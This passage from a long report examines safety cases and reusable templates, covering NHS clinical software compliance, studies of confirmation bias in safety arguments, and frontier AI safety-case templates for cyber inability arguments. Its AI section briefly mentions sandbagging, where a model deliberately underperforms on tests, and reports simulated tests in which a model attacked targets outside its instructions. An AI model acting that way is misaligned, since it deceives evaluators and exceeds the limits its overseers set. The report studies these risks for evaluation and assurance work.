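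The managers' worries suggest how teams could stop being candid over time. A team whose safety case embarrasses its board may write a more reassuring one next time, especially if the first brought no extra money. This is a guess, since most of these teams wrote only one or two safety cases.

### Setting out the risk instead of proving safety

In *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (2016), Sujan, Habli and colleagues proposed changing the purpose of a hospital safety case from showing a regulator that a service is acceptably safe to providing an "exposition of risk", which they thought would work better. Two of the five authors, Habli and Kelly, were at York.

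Their reasons were mainly practical. They had reviewed safety cases in the car, aviation, defence, nuclear, petrochemical and railway industries, where British companies have some experience of applying a shared principle that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable. Hospitals had no agreed level of acceptable risk, so calling a ward "acceptably safe" would have had no settled meaning. Sujan and colleagues also worried about box-ticking, for example that a chemical company might pay a consultancy for a standard report and hardly think about its own plant.

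The proposal also changes the incentive to look for favourable evidence. Suppose a hospital writes a safety case for its evening handover, and a nurse reports that the night doctor is often called away halfway through. If the top claim is "The handover is acceptably safe", the report counts against it, and the writer must fix the problem, explain it away or give up the claim. Including the report improves the document if the top claim is instead "These are the main ways in which the handover could harm patients, and this is what we have done about each", because leaving it out would make that claim less true.

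This goes further than Haddon-Cave's proposal to rename military safety cases "Risk Cases". It removes the claim of safety altogether, so the result is, strictly speaking, no longer a safety case.

An exposition of risk would not remove every temptation. A writer who wants to show that the list of risks is complete can pad it with trivial ones to make it look thorough. Somebody must also still decide whether the service should carry on as it is, and a manager who wants to keep the ward open can read a frank list of hazards as selectively as any engineer reads test results.

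Sujan and colleagues added the condition that regulators would need to promise hospitals that admitting to risks would not count against them. The managers who feared publicity and legal duties had no such promise, even though no regulator was going to read their teams' work. The teams still produced something close to what Sujan and colleagues wanted. Liberati and colleagues found that the teams were much better at describing risks than at arguing that they had controlled them.

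The same review found that companies had adopted safety cases without good evidence that they worked, because writing the reasoning down seemed obviously better. Researchers had also done more to help people write safety cases, including with reusable argument patterns and templates, than to help people review them.

### Two standards for health software

Software is the only part of the health service in England where safety cases are supposed to be routine. Two standards from 2009 apply to it. DCB0129 covers the companies that make health software, and DCB0160 covers the hospitals and other organisations that deploy it. (DCB stands for Data Coordination Board.) In its guidance on pumps, by contrast, the FDA asks only the manufacturer for a safety case.

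Both standards require a hazard log and a clinical safety case report, which summarises the argument and evidence that the software is safe. A clinical safety officer, who must be a registered health or care professional trained in clinical safety, oversees the work. A maker needs only one safety case for a product and can give it to every customer. Each hospital must then assess the product itself, because the risks also depend on its staff, patients and other computer systems. The standards therefore already distinguish between what people can reasonably copy and what they should examine again.

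According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, health bodies need only "have regard to" the current versions of these standards. Parliament has since created a stronger duty to comply with information standards, and NHS England expects to use it for future versions.

### Missing safety cases

The best figures on compliance come from Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*. In early 2025 they sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England and asked how many digital systems each one used and how many had the required reports. In total, 178 organisations reported 14,747 systems in use, counting a product again for each organisation that used it. Not all of them could give details of the reports:

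| Safety case reports held | Share of systems | Systems with usable data |
|---|---|---|
| Both the maker's and the deploying organisation's | 17.3% | 9,292 |
| Maker's only | 8.7% | 8,560 |
| Deploying organisation's only | 4.6% | 9,014 |
| Neither | 70.1% | 8,536 |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because different organisations answered different questions. Thirteen organisations reported both documents for every system they used, and the largest of these had 50 systems.

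The totals depend on what each organisation counted as a health system. Some hospital trusts reported three and others more than 1,000. Tavistock and Portman, a London mental health trust, counted five in its *Clinical safety of health IT systems*. When asked how many had both reports, it mentioned one system that it was still deploying. Some organisations may also have lost track of makers' reports they had received, since one admitted that it did not record them. Oskrochi and one of his co-authors sell clinical safety services, so they have a commercial interest in the problem, but the figures came from the NHS organisations. These figures are hard to reconcile with NHS England's description of a "mature digital clinical safety ecosystem".

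Many of the gaps concern old software. In October 2024 a council of clinical safety officers argued that systems with years of trouble-free use probably carried less risk. Oskrochi and colleagues reply that serious faults can go unnoticed for a long time. One in the national breast screening system lasted from 2009 to 2018 and affected 122,000 women. The council's argument resembles the belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway". It may yet become policy, since NHS England's 2026 consultation on the standards listed "proven in-use" as a possible way to justify old systems.

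These figures do not show that templates lead people to confirm a conclusion they have already chosen. An empty safety case is more misleading than a missing one, because it makes people think somebody has examined the software. A missing safety case offers no assurance that the software is safe, and a reviewer who asks for it will discover the gap.

### Empty safety cases

The 2025 survey counted safety cases but did not examine their contents. Oskrochi and colleagues acknowledge that some consist of "minimally adapted templates", that organisations sometimes fail to update them when the software changes, and that some organisations adopt another's safety case without tailoring it. They do not say how common these problems are. Oskrochi and Grimes (2026), in *What good looks like in clinical safety*, have since published a tool for assessing the quality of safety cases written under the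 two standards, which reviewers could use to measure these problems.

Hospitals have a strong incentive to use ready-made text. According to BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, the same researchers found that NHS trusts had an average of 1.3 full-time clinical safety officers each, and that this figure probably overstated the time available. The average trust in the survey used 107 systems, or about 80 per officer, which leaves an officer less than three working days a year per system. The officers' training typically lasts only 9 to 12 hours.

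Concentric Health's *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template* shows how much of a hospital's safety case a software maker can write for it. Concentric makes software for recording patients' consent to treatment. Its template is for the hospital's own safety case, which is supposed to cover local risks. The template lists 15 hazards, with six already rated moderate and nine low. It also states that "no further mitigation is required at this time" and that the software is appropriate for clinical use at the hospital, with a blank for the hospital's name.

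The template also states that a team whose members all understand the product reviews the hazards at least once a year. Concentric cannot know whether this will be true of any particular hospital. The hospital is supposed to name its safety officer, adapt Concentric's hazard log to local conditions and add the controls it is responsible for. A careful safety officer would do all this and change the ratings where necessary, but a hurried one could just fill in the names and have a finished document that describes a review nobody had carried out.

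Two of the 15 hazards apply only if the hospital has not connected the software to its other records in certain ways, so a hospital that has made both connections should have 13. If its finished safety case still gives a total of 15, which an inspector could check in a minute, probably nobody has adjusted the table.

Concentric has good reason to supply the list of hazards, because it knows its product better than any customer does. A hospital new to the software might not think of one hazard on the list, an operating session in which some patients' consent forms are not in the same place as the others. Supplying the ratings is harder to defend, because the likelihood of harm depends on local conditions such as how often the hospital's network fails. Concentric could have supplied the hazards and left the ratings and the conclusion blank. But this is only one template, and hospitals may rewrite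 it thoroughly before they sign it.

NHS Scotland publishes a safety case report template that leaves much more to the writer than Concentric's does. It has headings with instructions beneath them. One instruction is to list the hazard workshops held, with their dates, purpose and number of attendees. A writer could still fill this in dishonestly, but would have to invent the workshops. Concentric's template already includes the claim that a review takes place, which stays in the report unless someone deletes it.

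NHS England plans to develop "better tools and templates" as part of its review, and it suggested standardised templates in its consultation as one way to help organisations comply. The consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management*. The researchers who conducted the 2025 survey also want regulators to enforce the standards and include compliance in their assessments of NHS organisations. If regulators only count the reports, a hospital's quickest way to improve its score will be to sign documents its suppliers have already written.

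## Experiments on whether argument formats bias writers and reviewers

Surveys and accident reports can't easily separate the effect of a document's format from the effect of the people who chose it. For example, one hospital may read its supplier's safety case carefully before signing it, while another writes its own without much thought. An experiment could separate the two effects, but nobody appears to have published one that compares a template with a blank page. Researchers have instead studied diagram notations, argument patterns and methods of scoring an argument, usually without a comparison group. The studies of argument patterns are the most relevant to templates, and the rest of the evidence concerns safety cases, or arguments, in general.

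### What a good experiment would look like

Researchers could take one system, such as an insulin pump, and build ten known flaws into its design. They would give every engineer in the trial the same drawings, test results and incident reports, then randomly assign the engineers to three groups. One group would get a template that begins "The pump is acceptably safe", another would get the same headings under the question "Is the pump acceptably safe?", and the last would get a blank page. The researchers would then count how many of the ten flaws appear in each finished document.

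If engineers given the favourable sentence reported fewer flaws than those given the question, the fixed conclusion would be the cause, because the pages would otherwise be identical. To test the effect of a fixed list of questions, the template should include questions about only five of the flaws. These might help writers find those five but distract them from the others, and the total number of flaws found would then obscure both effects.

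Testing reviewers would require a separate trial, in which researchers would plant the same error in a standard paragraph for some reviewers and in a newly written one for the rest. The reviewers would first have to read several cases containing the standard paragraph, because they would not skim it out of familiarity the first time they saw it.

Such a trial would need a lot of people. Suppose engineers with a blank page report five of the ten flaws on average and engineers with a template report four. Even if all the engineers were equally able, the researchers would need about 40 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Engineers differ in ability, so the trial would need more.

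### Does the notation change the argument?

Chris Hobbs, an engineer at the software company BlackBerry QNX, ran an experiment on whether the notation people use to write a safety case influences the structure of their argument (*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, 2015). The abstract gives neither the number of participants nor the result. In *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (2019), Hobbs cited the experiment as "some evidence" that GSN leads to confirmation bias.

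That claim is cautious, but it still goes beyond the question he set out to answer. Two notations could lead people to arrange the same facts differently without making either group overlook a flaw, so an experiment has to measure what people leave out to show bias.

MITRE, an American research organisation, tested whether a structured format helps people evaluate and communicate arguments. The format was devised by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose work also influenced early research on safety cases. It separates a claim from the facts offered for it and from the reason those facts support it. Participants worked on the arguments in two articles of about 2,000 words each, and the format helped with only one. They found it hard to put an argument into Toulmin's form, and their structures varied greatly although they all started from the same text.

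This study is the closest to a controlled test of an argument format, but it did not concern safety, and nobody filled in a template. Its most useful finding for anyone planning a trial of templates is how much the arguments varied. If people turn the same article into very different arguments, a study with a handful of writers could not distinguish the effect of a template from ordinary differences between writers. A template would presumably make the arguments more alike, which would help a reviewer compare them, but they might also all omit the same hazard.

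### When engineers looked for reasons to doubt

Hobbs's later paper describes what happened when QNX changed the question it asked its engineers. Between 2010 and 2016, the company prepared six assurance cases for its operating system. It wrote each argument in GSN for the auditors, who were satisfied every time, and again for its own engineers as a Bayesian belief network, a diagram used to calculate the probability of a conclusion from the probabilities of whatever supports it.

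For the 2018 certification, QNX kept GSN but told its engineers to record every doubt they had about the system's safety and then try to eliminate it. These doubts, or defeaters, could be that a claim was wrong, that the evidence was wrong, or that sound evidence did not support the claim. The engineers eliminated most of them, but also found more than 20 problems that the earlier assurance cases had missed. Some were trivial. Others needed slower changes, and QNX sent its certification body 13 requests that admitted a departure from the rules and set out a plan to correct it.

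One problem involved the rule that programmers had to publish the results of a tool that checks code for likely errors whenever they submitted code for review. In earlier years the company had asked whether they followed this rule. The programmers said they did, and a sample of the records supported this. In 2018 the company asked whether anyone could think of a time when they had not. Some programmers then said that people did not always publish new results when they revised code and resubmitted it. This had bothered them for some time but had never seemed serious enough to report.

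The comparison has weaknesses. QNX examined the same product each time, so the engineers knew it better by 2018, and some of the problems may have arisen after 2016. Hobbs does not report how many new problems each earlier assurance case had found, so there is no baseline for the 20. People trying a new method may also work harder at it. The programmers' story is harder to explain in these ways, because they already knew about the lapse but had not mentioned it when asked the old question.

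This evidence is about fixed conclusions in safety cases generally. It also suggests the diagrams were not the main problem, since QNX used GSN both before and after the change. Hawkins similarly argues that safety cases need a better process, not more notations. A template could include the question "Can you think of any example of this not happening?" as easily as a favourable claim.

### Argument patterns in use

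Several researchers have given argument patterns to beginners. *Service Dependability with Continuously Revised Assurance Cases by Multiple Stakeholders* (2015) describes developers and operators of a computer service who had never written an assurance case. They received a lecture of about an hour on GSN and a set of patterns. The researchers concluded that the patterns were useful and that training was not a serious obstacle, but they found that collecting evidence was the hardest part. The participants made claims that required evidence they had not prepared, partly because assurance cases were new to them.

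A pattern might encourage this by letting a beginner write a respectable claim before anyone has done the test. It might equally have helped by revealing that the test was missing. Without a second group writing without a pattern, there is no way to tell which effect was larger.

Other trials are also better evidence that people can use patterns than that patterns make people more or less critical. For *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017), trained master's students applied an early version of a pattern in a practical course, and the researchers left an experiment with practising engineers for later. Yamamoto and Matsuno (2013), in *An evaluation of argument patterns to reduce pitfalls of applying assurance case*, proposed patterns to address mistakes that Japanese software engineers commonly made in training, and tried them on a system for managing network devices. Yamamoto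 (2014), in *An Evaluation of Argument Patterns Based on Data Flow*, applied a different set to a smart card system.

Szczygielska and Jarzębowicz (2017), in *Assurance Case Patterns On-line Catalogue*, report a more specific result in favour of patterns. They used patterns to rebuild part of an assurance case for a pump that lets patients control their own pain relief. Researchers at Kansas State University had written the original as an example for manufacturers, with about 750 elements and no explicit patterns. One pattern required a definition of the pump's intended use and surroundings, which the original had not stated explicitly. This definition matters because people have attributed injuries to using hospital pumps at home. However, the original was a generic example that its writers had deliberately left incomplete, so the omission does not show what a manufacturer would have missed.

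Of the 45 patterns in the same catalogue, 18 came from sources that gave only the structure of the argument, without the description that Kelly and McDermid wanted. An engineer who copies one of these gets no warning about when the pattern does not apply.

Software researchers have run the kind of comparison that is missing for argument patterns. Unger, Prechelt and Tichy (1998) had professional engineers maintain programs built with design patterns and simpler programs that did the same job. Design patterns are standard programming solutions, and they inspired argument patterns. The programs with patterns were sometimes harder to maintain. Maintaining code is a different task from judging safety, so the result does not transfer directly, but the study shows that researchers can compare a reusable pattern with a plainer alternative.

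Language models could make such a comparison much cheaper. Researchers already use them to fill in argument patterns and look for defeaters. Researchers could also give one model the same pump documents a thousand times, half with a template and half without, and compare the number of flaws it reported in each condition. The result would apply to engineers only if they respond to templates as the model does, but it would still be useful to a company that lets a model draft its safety cases.

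Automatic drafting may also remove one of a template's main advantages, which is that unfilled blanks are easy to see. A language model can put a fluent sentence in every blank even if no one has done the relevant test. An experiment should therefore count unsupported statements as well as missing ones. Measuring how closely the model's document resembles an expert's would not be enough, because the expert's document may have the same gaps.

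### Fallacies in real safety cases

The evidence in a safety case can be true and still not support the conclusion. For example, "Nobody has reported an overdose, so the pump cannot deliver one" is a fallacy, because nurses may have missed an overdose or not reported it. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Holloway and Knight looked for such errors in three industrial safety cases. They found a significant number, with common themes, and drew up a classification to help developers avoid these errors and regulators find them.

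Common themes could arise because writers copy each other's arguments or because engineers with similar training make similar mistakes on their own. Three cases are not enough to tell which, and the study did not compare safety cases with other kinds of safety document. The researchers found the fallacies themselves and did not test reviewers, so the study does not show how many an ordinary reviewer would have caught, or whether a standard format would have helped.

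Ladkin cited a study that, by his account, established that confirmation bias played no role in people's ability to detect logical fallacies. He said it was the only study he had found on the question. Even if its result holds for safety engineers, a reviewer who can spot bad reasoning may still not think to ask for the complaint records that the writer left out.

### Scores that make a weak argument look strong

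Some engineers have tried to make review less subjective by calculating how much confidence an argument deserves. A reviewer enters a confidence figure for each piece of evidence, and software combines these into a figure for the top claim. Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 such techniques for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Only two had any empirical assessment. Most of the techniques' inventors had instead presented an example in which the answer looked plausible.

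Graydon and Holloway reproduced the published examples for ten techniques, then looked for cases where each technique gave an implausible answer. They found such cases for nine. Where possible, they made only small changes to the inventors' examples, so that nobody could blame the result on misuse of the technique.

Averaging confidence scores can hide a serious flaw. In one technique, by Denney, Pai and Habli, confidence that a computation is correct is a weighted average of confidence in its specification and confidence in the proof that the software meets the specification. As an invented example, suppose engineers know the specification is wrong and give it 1 out of 5, but give the flawless proof 5. With equal weights, the computation scores 3, even though proving that software meets a wrong specification gives no reason to trust the computation.

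Readers of a template could make the same mistake without doing any arithmetic. A document with 19 of its 20 sections complete looks almost finished, even if the missing section covers overdoses.

Engineers still calculate confidence, sometimes for a more modest purpose. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, give an example with two independent reasons to believe that an algorithm is correct. The engineers are 90% confident in their test results, but think the tests lend the claim only 17% support. They are 50% confident in a mathematical proof that would fully support the claim if it were right. With no other grounds for belief, their formula gives

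1 − (1 − 0.90 × 0.17) × (1 − 0.50 × 1.00) ≈ 0.58.

Raising confidence in the proof to 90% would bring the total to about 92%, while perfect confidence in the test results would leave it below 59%, so the engineers should have somebody check the proof. This advice would still hold if the original guesses were quite far off, although the figure of 58% would not. Hobbs and his co-authors accept that such figures are only starting points and warn against believing a precise answer based on rough estimates.

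The calculation also treats the two reasons, the tests and the proof, as independent, but both could be worthless if the engineers misunderstood what the algorithm was for. Hobbs and his co-authors began their work after a similar discovery, when a badly calibrated instrument cast doubt on test results throughout a finished safety case.

### What practitioners think

Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, interviewed nine of the 45 people they invited. The nine worked on assurance cases in the car, railway, aviation and medical device industries, and included developers, safety analysts, academics and two assessors from an American federal agency.

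The participants generally liked assurance cases. In a follow-up survey, they rated the importance of the benefits for communication and for thinking about safety at an average of 3.86 out of 5. One analyst said that writing an argument down forced him to ask whether he had evidence for his assumptions.

Some of them worried that manufacturers could overlook or omit awkward aspects of safety. Cheng and colleagues linked this worry to confirmation bias and conflicts of interest, and listed it under the heading "Too flexible". It ranked sixth of seven challenges in importance, well behind the difficulty of navigating a very large assurance case.

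The heading suggests templates as a remedy. If manufacturers omit things because they have too much freedom, a list of compulsory questions would restrict them. One analyst said argument patterns had helped him a great deal, and four participants wanted people to share more examples, patterns or guidelines.

Nine volunteers can't represent the whole profession, and people who dislike assurance cases had less reason to accept the invitation. Interviews are also a poor way to measure this kind of bias, because an engineer who had overlooked unfavourable evidence would not know to mention it.

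### Is "confirmation bias" the right name?

A writer whose job is to argue that a pump is safe becomes biased when they stop looking for unfavourable evidence or give it too little weight. Arguing for safety is not necessarily a sign of bias. Any safety case will contain favourable sentences, so a fair experiment should count omitted flaws instead.

Ladkin accepted that readers might believe a safety case for bad reasons, but thought "confirmation bias" was the wrong name for this. A safety case may run to hundreds of pages, half of which the reader does not understand. The reader may accept it because it is long and honest people worked hard on it.

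Asking reviewers to argue that a system is unsafe might correct a tendency to look for favorable evidence, but it would not help reviewers who cannot follow the mathematics. They need a shorter document or a colleague with the right expertise. The term "confirmation bias" still fits writers who search only for favorable evidence.

Ladkin also argued that it is hard to accuse people of bias if they reach the truth. But most pumps that reach a regulator are probably safe enough, so a reviewer who approved them all without reading the submissions would usually be right. Planting known flaws in an experiment lets researchers tell whether a reviewer was careful or just lucky.

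Ladkin did see another kind of bias. An international standard for safety-related electronics lets companies reuse old software that has proved itself in use, provided they have "adequate documentation". He said that most people do not know what counts as adequate, and that assessors come under pressure to accept too little. His remedy was to spell out the evidence required. A template that did so would make an assessor's refusal easier to defend, though he based this on experience, not a trial.

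### Which effects have controlled support?

No controlled experiment on safety cases supports any of the six effects proposed at the start, three harmful and three helpful. The fixed conclusion has the best uncontrolled evidence, from QNX. There is also some uncontrolled evidence that blanks expose omissions, from the pain-relief pump and the earlier trials on a driverless vehicle and an aircraft system. The only evidence for skimmed wording comes from cases such as the walruses in the Gulf spill plans. Nobody appears to have tested whether reviewers learn from seeing the same argument repeatedly, or whether setting the pass mark in advance makes companies stricter.

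Habli and colleagues warn that safety cases face a "crisis of legitimacy" without better evidence that they work. They add that nobody has shown most other safety activities to be worth their cost either, so weak evidence for safety cases is not a reason to prefer the alternatives.

They sketch a study of aircraft software that would compare a safety case in GSN with a detailed hazard log and with the records that an existing software standard requires. Researchers would assess how well engineers understood how software failures contribute to hazards, then count software-related safety events over five years. Habli and colleagues suggest that a more rigorous argument might make little difference to a familiar braking system but prevent incidents in an aircraft that taxis itself. If templates also matter most for unfamiliar systems, researchers who tested only a standard pump could wrongly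 conclude that templates were harmless.

Habli and colleagues doubt that managers would pay for a real project to do its safety work twice, and they expect case studies to be more practical. They are probably right about a study that has to wait five years for accidents. But a trial with planted flaws needs only one set of documents and a few days of each engineer's time. Even a small trial, with experienced reviewers and a template that a regulator already uses, would be the first to measure directly how the template affects reviewers' attention.

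## Reusable safety-case templates for frontier AI

In 2024 researchers began publishing safety-case templates for the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, although nobody had tested how templates affect the people who write and review safety cases. One template, which a British government institute helped to write, is a nearly complete argument about hacking. Another, from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, is closer to a kit of parts. Nobody appears to have published a safety case that a developer wrote from either of them for a released model. The evidence on templates therefore comes from the two documents and one worked example. The other evidence, including an outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case, concerns safety cases in general.

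### The cyber inability template

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out an inability argument for cyberattacks. A developer would use it to argue that a model is not capable enough to raise cyber risk significantly, even with its safeguards switched off. The authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and the UK AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* points out that people already make this argument implicitly whenever they use capability tests to show that a model is safe.

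The template uses Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE), a simpler notation than GSN. Most of its arguments take one of two forms. Decomposition breaks a claim into parts. For example, "no unacceptable cyber risk" becomes a claim about each kind of attack. Substitution replaces a claim that is hard to test with a similar one that is easier to test. For example, "the model is bad at finding security flaws" becomes "the model failed a set of flaw-finding tasks". Each argument also needs a side-claim, such as that the parts cover the whole or that the tasks resemble real attacks.

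The template supplies the claims, and the developer fills in the rest:

| Step | Claim in the template | Blanks for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | The model; who gets access and how; the acceptable level of risk, which somebody else has to set |
| New kinds of attack | The model poses no unacceptable risk of novel attacks | Plans for monitoring, for revising the safety case and for taking the model offline |
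| Risk models | The model does not help particular attackers carry out particular known attacks | The list of attackers, methods and targets, with reasons for the choice |
| Proxy tasks | The model stays below a threshold on tasks that stand in for the attack | The tasks; the threshold; experiments or expert opinion to justify both |
| Test set-ups | The ways of testing cover the risk model | The set-ups, with expert support |
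| Results | The model stayed below the threshold | The scores; an independent check |
| Elicitation | The tests drew out the model's full ability | A record of the prompts, tools and extra training tried; transcripts; reviews and audits |

In the worked example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The target is critical national infrastructure, such as a power company. The developer has to show that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience. Developers need to test only the easiest attacks, on the theory that a model that fails at these will also fail at harder ones. This assumption is more reasonable for people than for AI models, which sometimes fail at things people find easy and succeed at things people find hard.

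The proxy tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find a string of text hidden in a computer system. A computer can score them. To choose the threshold, the developer needs to know how well non-experts and apprentices do with only internet search.

In an invented example, apprentices solve 16 of 40 tasks on average and the model solves 12, so the claim holds. But if the testers had given the model a web browser, better prompts and some extra training, it might have solved 18, and the claim would have failed. Elicitation is the effort to find out what the model can do with such help before a criminal does. Goemans and colleagues want the most thorough testers to keep trying new prompts and tools until the gains become small. The developer must also rule out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

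### Which answers could stop a release

The test score is the one entry that can directly contradict the claim above it, but the developer chooses both the tasks and the threshold. Goemans and colleagues list this as a defeater, because a company that wants to release a model has a reason to choose tasks the model does badly on. They suggest having outsiders validate the choice. Making the developer set the threshold before seeing the scores would be a simple protection, but the template does not require it.

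The elicitation record could also give an independent reviewer grounds to reject the safety case, for example if the transcripts show that the model failed half the tasks because of a broken tool. This only works if the reviewer reads the transcripts, and QinetiQ did not read the Nimrod reports.

The plans for novel attacks are the easiest part of the template to fill in without new scrutiny, because a company could attach the same monitoring plan and shutdown procedure to every model it releases. Even excellent plans would show that the company could respond to a new kind of attack, not that the model cannot carry one out. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm could come faster than the response and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises the same part of the template for going straight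 from the claim to the evidence with no argument to connect them.

The template also assumes three side-claims without evidence. One is that conventional and novel attacks together cover every possible attack. Goemans and colleagues consider this true by definition, but their definitions leave a gap. They define conventional attacks as using techniques that are well understood and currently observed, and novel attacks as using methods that are currently unknown. A technique that academics have described but no criminal has yet tried fits neither definition. The gap may be easy to close, but it shows why developers should read even the safest-looking assumptions before copying them.

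Unlike many lists of hazards, this template has a place for unforeseen risks. Such a risk would appear under novel attacks once monitoring detected it. By then the model would already be in use, so the entry could lead to a withdrawal but could not prevent the release. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge the problem, calling uncertainty about whether an analysis is complete perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases.

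### What the template leaves out

Goemans and colleagues offer their template as a proof of concept and acknowledge its limits. It covers only cyber risk, not other dangers such as biological weapons, and does not set an acceptable level of that risk. It informs the decision to release a model, not the earlier decision to train one. It lists defeaters but contains no developed responses to them. The institute adds that a full safety case would also need arguments about the company's safety culture and the competence of its staff.

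Under the definition of "uplift", a model counts as dangerous only if it raises an attacker to a higher tier of skill. A model that let an apprentice attack a hundred hospitals in the time it used to take to attack one would provide no uplift. Goemans and colleagues leave such increases in volume to future research, along with AI systems that act on their own, which they considered speculative in 2024.

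The claims are also either true or false, with no degrees of confidence. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to fix this by applying the Assurance 2.0 method to a cyber inability argument. They wanted to express belief in the top claim as a probability, partly to show developers which doubts matter most. Small doubts add up quickly in a long argument. If a conclusion depends on ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. The probabilities themselves would be guesses, and the calculation would have the problems that Graydon and Holloway found in others like it.

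### Models that outgrew the argument

When the institute published the template, it warned that confidence in an inability argument should fall as models approached the dangerous thresholds, and models then approached them quickly. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two newer models then substantially exceeded that pace.

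OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if, with no human help beyond a broad goal, it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and develop working exploits for them, or plan and carry out new attack strategies against such systems from start to finish.

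The AI Security Institute then tested OpenAI's models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network with no deliberately planted way in and a security design that had passed a review. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated fault stopped its last run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests in AISI’s Most Challenging Cyber* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

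Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. The first caveat does not help an inability argument, which has to hold without safeguards. The other two are good reasons to doubt that the model would always succeed against a real company, but a developer who relied on them would be arguing that defenders would stop the model, not that it lacks the ability. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, well within the budget of the template's data analyst.

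The template's central claim is therefore no longer credible for the strongest models. A developer could still make it for a small or old model, and perhaps for a strong model in some other field. But the claim is easy to stretch too far. With GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, a developer who chose Zero Energy as the proxy task could have truthfully reported that the model failed every attempt. Yet OpenAI had already rated Sol "High", the level below Critical. Failure to break into a very well-defended network is also weak evidence about whether a model can help a beginner attack a badly defended one.

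The institute expected developers of more capable systems to argue from safeguards instead, but thought they would still need a smaller inability claim, that the model is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally. That claim is now difficult to make too. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside its instructions in simulated tests, and did so more often than its predecessors. The institute ran these tests after other AI systems took unsanctioned action against real targets. Within two years, a risk that the template set aside as speculative had become a reason to test models.

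This is a reason to put an expiry date on a template, because a developer who found the 2024 document today would still see a complete and plausible argument with its conclusion already written. It isn't evidence of confirmation bias, since the people who wrote the template and the institute both expected the argument to weaken.

### The CSIRO framework

Lee and colleagues built their framework from a review of 112 studies. They think writing each safety case from scratch will not work for AI, because models change too quickly and many of the people who have to assure them have never written a safety case. They sort the possible contents into three kinds of claim, six kinds of argument and seven kinds of evidence, which writers can combine as needed.

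A safety claim may be absolute, relative to another system, limited to certain conditions of use, or based on something the system cannot do. The argument for it may rest, for example, on several layers of protection, a comparison with an older system, or an account of what caused a past failure and how the developer removed that cause. The evidence may include test results, expert opinion, mathematical proof, and studies of a model's internal workings.

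They then combine these parts into four longer outlines, which they call "patterns". Each has a top claim and the arguments for it, so the outlines are closer to templates than to Kelly and McDermid's fragments. The four outlines are for systems whose abilities emerge only through testing, systems with no correct answers to test against, systems that change constantly, and decisions that depend on numerical thresholds.

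Some of the sample arguments would be easy to fill in without new scrutiny. In one, the developer states that the system follows the company's safety framework and that no system which follows it poses unacceptable risks. The second claim is the one the safety case most needs to establish, yet a writer could copy it from one product to the next. Another sample argues that a system is safe because it resembles a safe one. Lee and colleagues warn that such comparisons weaken as the systems diverge. The Nimrod's safe early years became poor evidence about the modified aircraft for this reason.

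The thresholds could force a "no" if somebody sets them in advance, as Lee and colleagues recommend for some of them. But one of the tests they suggest is weaker than it looks. After an update, the developer has to show "no statistically significant degradation" from the previous version. Suppose an update doubles the rate of harmful errors from 3% to 6%, and the developer tests each version on 200 cases. A standard significance test would miss the change about 70% of the time. It would miss the change even more often with fewer cases, so the claim is easier to support when the developer tests less. Similarly, "All hazards in the log are mitigated" is easier to support when the log lists fewer hazards.

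The outline for systems whose abilities emerge through testing accommodates unforeseen risks better than the cyber template does. The developer records each newly discovered risk, explains its cause and describes the fix, and can do so before release. However, the example has no line for a risk that the developer has found but cannot fix.

### Two hundred tenders

Lee and colleagues tried the framework on a pilot system for assessing government tenders. Two people normally score each tender independently, but in the pilot the language model GPT-4o replaced one of them. Nobody knows the correct score for a tender, so the safety case is limited to the claim that the new process is "at least as safe, fair, and reliable" as the old one.

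They tested both arrangements on 200 synthetic tenders. The two human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and the human-AI pair 2.8%. In the safety case, they cite the difference of −0.2 percentage points as evidence that the new process is no worse. They also report, with 95% confidence, that inconsistency stayed below a threshold of 5%, and conclude that the government can safely adopt the system.

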